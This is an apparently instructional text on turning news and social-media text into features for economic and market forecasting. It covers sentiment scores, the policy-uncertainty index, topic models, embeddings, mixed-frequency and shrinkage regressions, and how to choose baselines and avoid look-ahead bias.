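Wagner and Metzler report that the indicator contains information about the next day's S&P 500 returns. They tested this only in sample, using one regression fitted to data from January 2016 to April 2026. Its outcome was the level of the S&P 500, standardized over the past year, rather than the return. The regression included five days of past index levels, five days of past sentiment, market volatility and the day of the week.

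A one-point rise in sentiment went with an S&P 500 price 0.020 standard deviations higher the next day, a statistically significant estimate. If the index had a standard deviation of 300 points over the year, that would be about 6 points. When Wagner and Metzler removed the part of sentiment that prices and earlier sentiment could explain, the estimate fell to 0.012 but remained significant. The corresponding estimate was significant for Bitcoin but not for a group of AI stocks.

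The relationship was stronger while the market was falling (0.038, against 0.011 at other times). A forecaster couldn't have used this directly, because Wagner and Metzler defined each fall as the period from a peak to a trough, and nobody can identify the trough until prices have risen again.

Wagner and Metzler ran one out-of-sample test, with a different target, the weekly survey in which the American Association of Individual Investors asks its members whether they expect stocks to rise or fall. They fitted a regression on data from before 2024 and forecast the next week's survey result through the end of 2025. Adding the Reddit indicator to the previous survey value lowered the RMSE from 0.1025 to 0.1013, a relative RMSE of 0.99. They standardized the data over the full sample for this test, so later posts could have slightly influenced the indicator. The result is mild evidence that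 Reddit posts help predict what other investors will say, but it doesn't show that they predict prices.

### Comparing scores with human readers

Mavillonio and colleagues checked their scores against human ratings instead of prices. Their study, published by the ECB in September 2026, used 143,755 finance articles from 2025. They paid 444 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate a sample of 588 articles, with three ratings per article. The raters also guessed what others would say and earned a bonus for close guesses, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

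Word lists did much worse than FinBERT in one comparison because the cut-offs for labeling articles were wrong for them. Mavillonio and colleagues called an article positive only if its score was above 0.33 and negative only if it was below −0.33, but word-list scores are small because most words are neutral. One word-list score stayed between −0.18 and 0.25 across the entire collection, so it could not have labeled anything positive or negative. The FinBERT scores achieved 0.67 to 0.69 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the negative, neutral and positive classes, while both word-list scores achieved 0.187. Since 39 percent of the rated articles were neutral, calling every article neutral gives exactly that result.

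Comparisons that don't depend on the cut-offs are more informative. FinBERT's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.75, and the word lists' scores at about 0.70. In regressions fitted to the whole sample, FinBERT explained 55 to 58 percent of the variation in ratings and the word lists 52 to 53 percent. On later articles held out from the fitting, FinBERT's basic score explained 63 percent and the word lists only 30 and 18 percent. FinBERT seems to match readers better, though it's unclear why the word lists did so much worse on the later articles.

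Shapiro and colleagues' earlier test of BERT was less decisive. On 100 held-out articles, BERT and their best word-based model both had rank correlations of 0.60 with the raters. The word-based model's correlation was only 0.49 on all 800 articles, which shows how much a result from 100 articles can vary.

### Why matching readers isn't enough

Mavillonio and colleagues leave forecasting to future work, and their results don't show which score would forecast better. Like Shapiro and colleagues, they told their raters to judge the tone of the language, not the economic substance. An article that reports fast growth but expresses concern about overheating therefore counts as negative. A score that reproduces this rating is accurate by the study's standard, but someone forecasting GDP may care more about the growth.

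Averaging also makes accuracy on single articles less important. Suppose a method's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 per article and are unrelated across articles. In an average of 400 articles, the standard deviation of the error shrinks to 0.025. A method with errors half as large would reduce it to 0.0125, which hardly matters if the monthly index typically moves by 0.1. Errors that many articles share don't average out. When inflation is falling, hundreds of articles contain words such as "fell" and "drop", and a word list can misread all of them in the same direction. FinBERT's advantage could be valuable in those months, but a test on individual articles doesn't separate shared errors from unrelated ones.

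A sentiment index can lose useful information even when every text is labeled correctly. Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024) used language models to analyze more than 77 million messages on a social media site for investors. Stock returns tended to be lower after optimistic posts based on technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices, and higher after optimistic posts about fundamentals, such as a company's earnings. Both kinds of post would correctly be labeled positive, so their effects would partly cancel in an index that adds them together.

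## Word counts, topics, events and embeddings

To separate such effects, a forecaster needs features that record what a text is about. The simplest is a count of articles containing chosen words. The most detailed is an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text.

### Counting articles about policy uncertainty

The best-known word count in economics is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten large US newspapers from 1985 onward for articles with at least one term from each of these groups:

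- "economic" or "economy"
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Let Xᵢₜ be the share of newspaper i's articles in month t that match. Dividing Xᵢₜ by the paper's own standard deviation, σᵢ, keeps a paper with erratic coverage from dominating. The average of the results over all papers is Zₜ, and the index is

EPUₜ = 100 × Zₜ / Z̄

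where Z̄ is the average of Zₜ over 1985 to 2009. With only two papers, suppose that 0.8 percent of articles match in one (σ = 0.1) and 0.3 percent in the other (σ = 0.05). Then Z = (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, and if Z̄ is 5, the index is 140. The standard deviations also cover 1985 to 2009, so a test that uses the published index to forecast 1995 weights the papers with later data.

Baker and colleagues chose the policy words through an audit in which students read 12,009 articles using a 65-page guide. They tried about 32,000 combinations of 15 terms that came up often in articles about policy uncertainty and kept the one with the lowest combined rate of false positives and false negatives. The audit ran to 2012, so the list reflects knowledge that forecasters in earlier years didn't have. This probably matters little, because words like "Congress" are general and dropping any one term barely changes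 the index.

An article has to match all three groups, which excludes a lot of political news. The US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but only 1 percent mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index showed no large spike.

The rule still includes some articles it shouldn't. The students' guide counts uncertainty about tax revenue if it comes from policy choices but not if it comes from economic conditions, and a keyword search can't tell these apart. The rule also misses articles that use other words. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) found that the keywords caught 45 percent of the articles the students had flagged, while the best of several fine-tuned language models caught 82 percent. Fine-tuning needs thousands of labeled articles. *Beyond Keywords* (Trust, 2026) avoids most of the hand labeling by prompting several language models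 to label articles, combining their answers, and training a smaller classifier on the combined labels.

Baker and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between their quarterly index and one built from the students' labels. In Hartley's monthly comparison for 2006 to 2012, the correlation was only 0.24 for the keywords and up to 0.78 for a language model. The keyword correlation is probably low partly because the comparison used only 818 articles, about ten a month.

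A better classifier can also change what the index measures. In data for 1900 to 1950, stock returns were lower in months when the keyword index rose. Hartley's language-model index showed this relationship only when he restricted it to articles with a negative tone. His explanation is that the keywords tend to find alarmed coverage, while the model also finds calm reports about policy. When he counted only the negative articles the model was most confident about, the relationship disappeared again, and words about the military and foreign countries became much rarer. A forecaster who switches to a more accurate classifier therefore has to test the forecasts again, because the new index may leave out the articles that made the old one useful.

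### Counting every term

A forecaster can count thousands of terms instead of choosing a few, and use the forecasting model to find which ones matter. The counts go into a *term-frequency table* with a row for each month and a column for each term. Each entry is the term's average count per article, so if "recession" appears twice in one of a month's two articles and not at all in the other, its entry is 1. Turrell and colleagues built their table of 9,660 terms this way, including phrases of up to three words, such as "bank run". The table doesn't record word order except within these phrases.

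Researchers often reweight the counts with *tf-idf* (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A common version is

tf-idf = ln(1 + f) × ln(1 + N/n)

where f is how often the term appears in the article, N is the number of articles, and n is the number that contain the term. This suits a search engine, which looks for words that set one article apart. It suits a forecaster less well, because it reduces a word's weight just when every newspaper starts using it. For a word that appears three times in an article, the score falls from 3.3 to 1.5 if the number of articles containing it rises from 5 to 25 out of 50. For their single-word indicators, such as "uncertain", Turrell and colleagues divide by the second logarithm instead of multiplying, so the same change raises the score from 0.6 to 1.3. They also compute N and n separately for each day, which keeps later articles out of the weights.

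Turrell and colleagues fitted their models on 36 months of data at a time, and an ordinary regression can't estimate 9,660 coefficients from 36 observations. One solution is shrinkage, which penalizes large coefficients. Another is to combine the table's columns into a smaller number before fitting the regression.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation finds topics

A *topic model* compresses the columns by grouping words that tend to appear in the same articles. The most common one in economics is *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It assumes that an article came about as follows:

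1. The article gets a set of topic shares, such as 70 percent oil and 30 percent cars.
2. For each word, chance picks a topic according to those shares.
3. Chance then picks the word according to that topic's probabilities.

Nobody writes this way, but the assumption gives a usable formula:

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × β(k, w)

Here θ(d, k) is topic k's share of article d, and β(k, w) is the probability of word w in topic k. If "price" has a probability of 0.04 in the oil topic and 0.01 in the car topic, its probability in this article is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.031. (The "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution from which LDA draws the shares and the word probabilities.)

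The researcher sees only the words and has to work backward to the topics. A standard method, *Gibbs sampling*, starts by giving every word in the archive a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, with probabilities proportional to

(how common the word is in the topic) × (how common the topic is in the article)

For example, an article might contain the word "plant" and 40 other words, 30 currently assigned to a car topic and 10 to a farming topic. If "plant" makes up 2 percent of the car topic and 1 percent of the farming topic, multiplying each count by the matching percentage gives 0.6 and 0.1, so "plant" is assigned to the car topic with a probability of about 86 percent. The full formula adds small constants so no probability is exactly zero. After many passes, words that occur together end up in the same topics.

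In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Market Analysis with Newspaper Articles*, Okuneva (2025) fitted an LDA topic model to German business news from 1991 to 2009, with 4,500 passes through the text. She chose 200 topics because a larger number hardly improved the fit and made the topics too narrow to interpret. LDA doesn't name its topics, so she labeled them by hand. One with the top words "cars", "vehicle" and "manufacturer" became "Automotive Industry".

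The number of topics may not affect results much. *Does Overnight News Explain Overnight Returns?* (2025) used 200 topics for nearly two million articles and reports similar results with 100 and 500. Two runs on the same archive can produce different topics by chance, so *Choosing News Topics to Explain Stock Market Returns* (2020) starts ten runs and keeps those that best explain returns in a validation sample, though the selected runs still need an out-of-sample test.

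### From topic shares to a signed series

Forecasters turn topics into a time series by computing each topic's share of the day's news. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (*News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, 2020) did this for 80 topics in 22.5 million Dow Jones articles, then averaged the daily shares by month. Okuneva instead merged each day's articles into one document and estimated that document's topic shares, which gives longer articles more weight.

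The topic shares for a day add up to one, so a topic's share can fall even when its coverage doesn't change. If 20 of 100 equally long articles are about oil, oil's share is 0.20. If an election then adds 100 articles of the same length and oil still gets 20, its share drops to 0.10. To measure the amount of coverage, a forecaster can multiply the share by the total number of articles.

A topic share also doesn't distinguish good news from bad. Multiplying it by a tone score fixes this. If oil has a share of 0.20 and the oil articles have an average tone of −0.5, the signed value is −0.10. Okuneva used a cruder version. For each topic and day, she took the 11 articles with the largest share of the topic, used a classifier to label their tone, and multiplied the topic's share by +1 or −1 according to the majority. The classifier was right only about two-thirds of the time on test articles.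 If all 11 articles have the same tone and the errors are independent, the majority would be right about 88 percent of the time.

Applying the sign made a large difference for Okuneva's topic on German carmakers. The topic's share of the news stayed near 1 percent from 2006 onward, while the signed series dropped sharply in the financial crisis. Nearly all the news in her topic on recessions is bad, so applying the sign mostly turned that series upside down.

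Multiplying the share by the tone also loses information. A share of 0.10 with a tone of −1 gives −0.10 too, and heavy coverage with a neutral tone gives zero, the same as no coverage. Including the share and the tone as separate features along with their product avoids this but adds coefficients to the model.

### Why topics leak, and what to do about it

Estimating topics on the whole archive lets later events shape the features for earlier dates. In an archive that runs from 1990 to 2020, the thousands of articles from 2008 about subprime loans, Lehman Brothers and bailouts would probably produce a separate topic. A 2006 article about struggling mortgage lenders would then be assigned largely to that topic, and the 2006 series would rise and appear to predict the crisis. A forecaster in 2006 had no such topic and might have classed the article as ordinary housing news. This leak occurs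 even though LDA uses no economic data. It can be worse in versions that do use outcomes, as in the overnight-returns study, where stock price reactions help form the topics.

One remedy is to freeze the topics. Okuneva kept the word probabilities from 1991 to 2009 fixed and estimated only the topic shares of articles from 2010 to 2018. Ellingsen and colleagues also estimated their topics only on an initial training period. But frozen topics get out of date. For example, a model frozen in 2009 has no probability for "Brexit" and has to skip the word.

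The alternative is to re-estimate the topics at each forecast date with all the text published so far, recompute their past values, and refit the forecasting regression. This is slow with millions of articles. The topic numbering also changes between runs, so topic 27 might be about recessions in one run and football in the next. Turrell and colleagues left topic models out of their comparison partly for this reason. The forecasts don't depend on the numbering, because the forecaster refits the regression each time, but nobody can follow one topic's coefficient from month to month.

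RollingLDA estimates topics on a warm-up period, such as the first 12 months, then adds each new month using only the topic assignments of the last few months (*Narrative Shift Detection*, 2025). The topics can change gradually, and according to *Zeitenwenden* (2024) new documents don't alter earlier assignments. *Scalable Dynamic Topic Modeling with Clustered Latent Dirichlet Allocation (CLDA)* (2016) instead estimates topics separately for each period, then links similar ones by clustering. In a forecasting test, the clustering must also use only periods up to the forecast date.

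Even with frozen topics, choosing among them with hindsight can leak future information into the forecasts. Okuneva reduced her 200 topics to the 10 that most often had the strongest correlations with GDP growth across 34 data vintages from 2010 to 2018, the same years she used to test the forecasts. She acknowledges the risk and reports similar results when she chose the topics using only the first vintage.

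### Event categories

LDA would probably put analyst upgrades and downgrades in one topic because the articles share most of their words, but an *event category* separates them. RavenPack, a company that sells news data to investors, assigns stories to categories by matching their wording against fixed templates. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) uses 873 of these categories, such as "analyst-ratings-change-negative", which belong to 38 broad groups. A forecaster can give each category a column that equals 1 if it appears in today's news about a company and 0 otherwise. The paper instead replaces each category with the average return that followed it in earlier years, which reduces hundreds of columns to one.

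Most categories record something the story states, but the vendor chose which distinctions to make, perhaps already knowing which ones move prices. A check for this hindsight used only the 38 groups and a direction taken from ten word pairs, such as "raise" and "cut". This cruder scheme kept most of the predictive power, so hindsight in the finer categories can't account for much of it.

A template finds only the types of events that someone has already defined. A new kind of event, such as the first lockdown of a pandemic, may have no category until the vendor adds one.

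### Embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a vector of numbers and doesn't need a list of events. A language model splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one that also reflects other words in the text, so "plant" gets a different vector in "car plant" than in "tomato plant". *Pooling* combines the token vectors into one for the whole text, usually by averaging. If three tokens have the vectors (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), the text gets (0.3, 0.4). One study pooled the token vectors of headlines from two models, RoBERTa-large and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, whose vectors have 1,024 and 5,120 numbers respectively.

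A monthly forecast needs another average, over all the month's articles. *News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* (2025) warns that the sum of two embeddings may not correspond to any meaningful text. The vectors of articles with opposite meanings can also partly cancel. Averaging does no harm in a linear model with fixed coefficients, because forecasting from the average vector gives the same result as averaging the forecasts from each article. With a neural network the two results can differ, and averaging the vectors first may discard information the network could have used.

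Embeddings need a supervised step because no single number in them means "good for factory output". The forecaster has to learn from past outcomes which combination of numbers predicts the target. One study used ridge regression, a form of shrinkage, for this step. *News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* first compressed 1,536 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most across texts. Those combinations may reflect the subject or style of the writing, and the method can drop a combination that matters for the forecast.

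A headline's embedding partly reflects which company the headline is about, so a model can predict returns from the company's identity while appearing to respond to the news. To address this, one method splits each embedding into parts for the event category, the company, and everything else.

The language model itself can introduce hindsight. Llama-2's training text ran to September 2022, but He's test forecasts begin in 2004, so He repeated the analysis with a model trained only on text from before the sample. This precaution can matter, since the models in *DatedGPT* (2026) mostly forecast returns better when their training included later text.

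### Choosing between them

| Feature | Interpretability | Data needs | Stability over time | Main source of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | High; anyone can read the matching articles | A word list, or many past outcomes if there are thousands of terms | The rule stays fixed, but language changes | Words chosen after the event |
| Topics | Moderate; people name them from their top words | A large archive, but no labels | Topics change when re-estimated and get out of date when frozen | Later text used to form or select topics |
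| Event categories | High | A vendor's data or hand-written templates | Fixed until someone revises the categories | Distinctions added once they proved important |
| Embeddings | Low | A pretrained model and many past outcomes | Fixed for one model, but a new model changes every number | Later text in the model's training data |

The number of past outcomes may determine which text representation to use. When Okuneva made her first GDP forecast, she had about 18 years of quarterly figures, or roughly 70 outcomes, and her forecasts were better with 10 topics than with all 200. The study by He used returns for several hundred companies on each trading day, enough to estimate thousands of weights. Forecasting quarterly GDP from embeddings would also require estimating thousands of weights, but with only the roughly 70 outcomes Okuneva had.

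## Putting text features into a forecasting model

The regression yₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + η xₜ + εₜ uses one text feature from one month. In practice a forecaster has months of text, often scored daily or weekly, and may have thousands of features. Forecasters rarely have enough past outcomes to estimate a separate coefficient for each, so the methods below all restrict the coefficients.

### Lags and direct forecasts

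News can take months to show up in output. If manufacturers report weak orders in March, their factories may cut production in April and May. A *distributed-lag regression* allows for this by including past values of the feature:

yₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + γ₀ xₜ + γ₁ xₜ₋₁ + … + γₖ xₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

OTexts' *9.6 Lagged predictors* gives the example of an advertising campaign that affects sales for some time after it ends. In a model of output growth with current and lagged news sentiment x and coefficients γ₀ = 0.1, γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1, one month of unusually gloomy news (x = −1) directly lowers growth by 0.1 point that month, 0.2 the next and 0.1 the month after.

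This equation works for a nowcast because the month's news is already out. Using it in April to forecast October's output would require the tone of October's news. One option is to forecast one month at a time and feed each result into the next step. However, *Forecasting with Exogenous Regressors*, part of the documentation for the software package arch, explains that this requires an expected future value for every outside predictor. Predicting the tone of news six months ahead could well be harder than predicting output.

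A *direct forecast* avoids the problem by regressing the future outcome on text already published:

yₜ₊ₕ = αₕ + βₕ yₜ + ηₕ xₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

The forecaster fits a separate regression for each horizon h, so tone can matter a lot at nine months and not at all at one month. Barbaglia and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each forecast date before the official release.

Recent text can't help estimate the coefficients of a model that forecasts output twelve months ahead. At the end of April 2026, official output figures run only to March, so the latest tone score that a forecaster can pair with an outcome is from March 2025. The forecaster can still use later news to make the forecast, but has to assume that its relationship with output hasn't changed.

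### Combining weekly text with a monthly target

The easiest way to use weekly tone in a monthly regression is to average it, which gives a three-week-old article as much weight as yesterday's. *Mixed-data sampling* (MIDAS) regression estimates the weights instead:

yₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + η Σⱼ wⱼ xₜ,ⱼ + εₜ, where Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here xₜ,ⱼ is the tone in week j, counting back from the newest. Suppose that weekly tone, from newest to oldest, was −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted tone is

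0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.14

Equal weights give −0.05. The weighted figure is nearly three times as negative because the news got worse during the month.

To avoid estimating every weight freely, the forecaster usually makes them follow a curve. A common choice is the Beta curve, in which the weight is proportional to

uᵃ⁻¹ (1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹

where u runs from 0 for the newest text to 1 for the oldest. Setting a = b = 1 gives equal weights. With a = 1 and b = 7, text from halfway back gets 1/64 of the weight of the newest text, and with a = b = 3 the middle of the period counts most. Two numbers therefore set the weights for any number of days.

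*Unrestricted MIDAS* drops the curve and gives each week its own coefficient. *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes this as splitting one high-frequency predictor into many low-frequency ones. The method is practical for four weeks of one tone score, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) gives the example of 35 monthly predictors with a year of lags each, which requires 420 coefficients. Quarterly US GDP growth since the Second World War has fewer than 300 observations.

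MIDAS also works for forecasting bad outcomes rather than average ones. In *Words Matter*, Isler (2025) built a weekly tone index from US companies' annual and quarterly reports and used it to estimate how low quarterly GDP growth might fall in an unfavorable case.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Adding lags and features until the regression fits well is tempting, but freerangestats.info's *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017) calls it a trap when data are scarce. Stepwise selection, which adds or removes variables one at a time, doesn't solve the problem. *Shrinkage* is more promising. It chooses the coefficients θⱼ that minimize

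(1/T) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ [ρ Σ |θⱼ| + (1 − ρ) Σ θⱼ²]

The first part is the average squared error over the T training periods, where ŷₜ is the model's fitted value. The second part penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting ρ = 0 gives *ridge* regression, ρ = 1 gives the *lasso*, and values in between give the *elastic net*. The forecaster standardizes the features before fitting the model, because otherwise the penalty would depend on their units.

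The table shows what each penalty does to two coefficients when λ = 0.2 and the features are uncorrelated.

| Method | Stronger feature | Weaker feature |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Lasso | 0.20 | 0 |
| Elastic net (ρ = 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Ridge regression shrinks coefficients in proportion to their size, which suits a large set of features that each contribute a little, such as word counts. The lasso shrinks each one by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero, so it suits cases where only a few features matter. It is less reliable when features are nearly identical. If two word lists give almost the same tone score, for example, the lasso may keep one this month and the other next month. The elastic net tends to keep both and split the coefficient between them, while still dropping features that contribute little.

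Babii and colleagues used a variant, the *sparse-group lasso*, which treats all the lags of one series as a group. The method can drop the whole group or shrink individual terms within it. They nowcast US GDP growth from 2002 to mid-2017 with 34 economic series, 8 financial series and 76 series measuring how much attention the Wall Street Journal gave to different topics. The table gives RMSE relative to a regression on the previous quarter's growth.

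| Method | Two months before quarter's end | One month before | At quarter's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Ridge | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Sparse-group lasso | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Sparse-group lasso, economic series only | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With 118 series, the standard methods barely improved on a regression with one predictor. The sparse-group lasso did much better, but it also used smooth lag curves, while the other methods estimated a separate coefficient for every lag. In Babii and colleagues' small-sample simulations, an ordinary lasso with smooth curves also did well, so the curves probably account for much of the advantage.

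The last two rows show that adding news and financial series improved the nowcast one month before the quarter's end, made it worse two months before, and hardly changed it at the end. The largest gains came during the financial crisis. Because Babii and colleagues added both kinds of data at once, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the news.

### Factor models and forecast averaging

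A *factor model* condenses many series into a few weighted averages, usually by principal component analysis, and uses those averages as predictors. This suits official economic data because employment, orders and production tend to fall together in a recession, so one factor can summarize dozens of series. It suits text less well because the strongest common movement in a set of news topics might come from election coverage and not help forecast output. Consistent with this, the sparse-group lasso kept economic series much more often than news series. A forecaster can therefore use factors for the official data and the lasso or elastic net for the text.

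Factor models and ridge-like methods are old but still competitive for short economic series. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which language models adapted to numerical forecasting did no better than either. (Neural networks can also combine numbers and text directly.)

*Forecast averaging* fits several small models and averages their forecasts. Barbaglia and colleagues added each of their six tone scores to the baseline separately, then averaged the six forecasts. At the 10 percent significance level, the average beat the baseline for industrial production, employment and consumer prices. A lasso using all the predictors together beat the baseline only for employment, and neither method beat it for GDP.

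Averaging does well partly because it is another form of shrinkage. In the average of six forecasts, each tone score has one-sixth of the effect it had in its own regression. This limits the error from relying on the wrong score, so averaging is a good choice when the sample is short and nobody knows which feature will work. If only one score is useful, though, averaging removes most of its effect. One remedy is to weight the forecasts by past accuracy. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) based its weights on each model's errors in the training data and gave the worst model no weight.

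### Why every choice belongs inside the training window

Suppose a forecaster tests all 112 combinations of 7 word lists and 16 lag patterns on data from 2010 to 2019 and reports the best one. Suppose also that tone has no predictive value, so the relative RMSEs vary around 1 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the 112 results were independent, the best would average about 0.95, an apparent improvement of 5 percent. Similar word lists give similar results, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

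A fair test repeats the choice of word list, lags and penalty at each forecast date. For a forecast made in January 2010, the forecaster uses only the data available then and sets aside part of it, such as 2008 and 2009. They choose the settings that work best on that part, refit the model on all the data available in January 2010, and make the forecast. In February they repeat the process and may choose a different word list. Babii and colleagues chose their penalties by *cross-validation*, which sets aside each part of the training data in turn. They used blocks of consecutive quarters because neighboring quarters are too alike for a random split to test the model properly.

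The forecaster must also decide how far back the training data should go. An *expanding window* keeps everything since the start of the archive, while a *rolling window* keeps only a fixed length of recent data, such as the last five years. Rolling windows adapt better when language changes. Suppose the true effect of a tone score was 0.1 for ten years and has been 0.4 for the past five. An expanding window would give an estimate of about 0.2, and a five-year rolling window about 0.4. But the rolling estimate uses a third of the data, so its standard error is about 1.7 times as large.

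Rolling windows also lose rare events. A model trained in 2019 would have had little data linking the word "virus" to a collapse in factory output. After spring 2020, either kind of window would contain that link, but by 2026 a five-year rolling window would have dropped it. A rolling window is usually better for gradual changes in vocabulary, while an expanding one may be better for crises. The forecaster should make this choice with training data too.

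### Selecting from 4,928 tone series

Ardia, Bluteau and Boudt (2019), in *Questioning the news about economic growth*, used the elastic net to settle most of these choices. They took 338,408 articles about the US economy, published in major US newspapers from 1994 to 2016, and sorted them into 44 topics, such as job creation and home prices. They scored every article with seven word lists and averaged the scores by topic and day. They then combined the past 180 days of scores using 16 Beta curves, which produced 7 × 44 × 16 = 4,928 tone series.

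Ardia and colleagues forecast the growth of industrial production over the next one, three, six, nine or twelve months. Their baseline was unusually rich, with past growth and roughly 130 to 150 other series, among them employment, interest rates, stock market measures, the Economic Policy Uncertainty index and consumer confidence surveys. They entered these series into the elastic net individually in one version of the baseline and first condensed them into factors in the other, then added the tone series to each version.

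They re-estimated every model on a rolling 60-month window, which left far more candidate predictors than observations. For twelve-month forecasts, the window ended a year before the forecast date so that the outcomes in it had already happened. Cross-validation gave unstable results with so little data, so they instead chose among 700 penalty settings using a score that adds a term for each coefficient to the squared error.

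The test forecasts ran from 2001 to 2016 (from 2003 for the twelve-month horizon). Bluteau's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Latent Variables in Economics and Finance* (2019), contains the same study and gives the errors in percentage points of growth.

| Horizon | Individual series: RMSE without text | With text | Relative RMSE | Factors: relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
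| 3 months | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 6 months | 4.86 | 3.93 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 9 months | 7.01 | 4.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 12 months | 6.39 | 5.19 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The gains were statistically significant at nine and twelve months but not at shorter horizons. At six months, the average absolute error with individual series barely changed (2.36 without text and 2.35 with it). The drop in RMSE at that horizon looks large because adding text reduced a few very large misses, mostly during the financial crisis.

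Ardia and colleagues suggest that text helps at long horizons because the mood in the news takes time to affect spending, production and investment. The results by period suggest another explanation, at least for the size of the gain. With individual series, more than nine-tenths of the reduction in squared error at nine months came in 2010–2016. Text made no difference before the crisis and lowered the RMSE only from 8.58 to 7.94 during it. In the calmer years afterward, the baseline's RMSE was still 8.47, while the text model's was 4.93. Output grew slowly in those years, so even a forecast of no change would probably have beaten the baseline, which probably did badly because its five-year windows still contained the crisis. Text clearly helped this baseline, but it might have helped a more stable one much less, and none of the four models was a plain regression on past growth.

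Letting the elastic net choose among the tone series was important. When Ardia and colleagues averaged all the tone series into one index and added it to the individual economic series, the nine-month RMSE was 8.37, worse than with no text. With factors, the single index did help, lowering the RMSE from 8.36 to 6.23. Keeping the lag curves separate mattered most. With the individual economic series, averaging over the curves but keeping the topics and word lists separate gave the same errors as the no-text baseline to two decimals at every horizon, which suggests that the elastic net ignored the text almost entirely. With factors, the same averaging raised the nine-month RMSE from 4.58 to 6.99, still below the baseline's 8.36.

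The selection took place inside each training window, but the list of candidates was drawn up outside it. Several of the word lists date from 2010 or later, although the forecasts start in 2001. The lists contain mostly general vocabulary, so this probably gave the text models only a small advantage. Sentometrics Research's *U.S Topical Economic Sentiment* offers the tone data for academic use, so other researchers can test the data against a simpler baseline.

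## Testing whether the text improved the forecast

Ardia and colleagues' text model had much smaller errors than their baseline, but a forecast of no change would probably have beaten that baseline too. Forecasters therefore need to choose the baseline carefully before running any statistical test.

### Choosing the baseline

The easiest baseline to beat is a naive forecast, such as last month's change or the long-run average. A regression on the target's own history is usually harder to beat, and adding standard indicators, such as employment, orders and interest rates, often makes it harder still. Surveys of professional forecasters and market prices tend to be the hardest, because forecasters and traders have already read the news. The same text can therefore improve on a naive forecast but add nothing to a survey or market price.

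Kabiri, Landon-Lane and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Sentiment on Judgement and Econometric Model Based Forecasts*, compared one news index with several of these baselines. They counted words expressing excitement or anxiety in 3.3 million Reuters stories and forecast five US series from 2007 to early 2020. The table's first three results columns give the RMSE of three-month-ahead forecasts relative to that of a regression on the target's own history. The "indicators" are the other four series.

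The last column comes from a regression of the Survey of Professional Forecasters' one-quarter-ahead errors on the news index and the five series. The *p-value* is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if the index had no predictive value. A small p-value suggests that the professionals missed information in the news.

| Target | History and news | History and indicators | History, indicators and news | p-value for news in the survey's errors |
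|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.73 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.06 |
| 3-month Treasury rate | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| 10-year Treasury rate | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

For the 10-year Treasury rate, the news index gave a statistically significant 2 percent improvement over forecasts based on the rate's own history, but it explained none of the professional forecasters' errors. Either their forecasts already contained the same information, or the roughly 50 quarters of data were too few to detect what they had missed.

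In the row for industrial production, adding news to the indicators lowered the RMSE by 8 percent, but the indicator models with and without news both did worse than a regression on past output alone. A baseline with more variables isn't always more accurate. The right baseline is the most accurate forecast available without text, even if it is simple.

Kabiri and colleagues conclude that news improves forecasts one and three months ahead, because a model that included it was the most accurate in seven of ten comparisons. This count is weak evidence. In four of the seven, the most accurate model used separate coefficients for recessions, and the best model without news came within 1 percent of its mean squared error. Forecasters also couldn't have used the models with separate recession coefficients at the time, because the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions,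 announced the start of the 2007 recession a year after it began.

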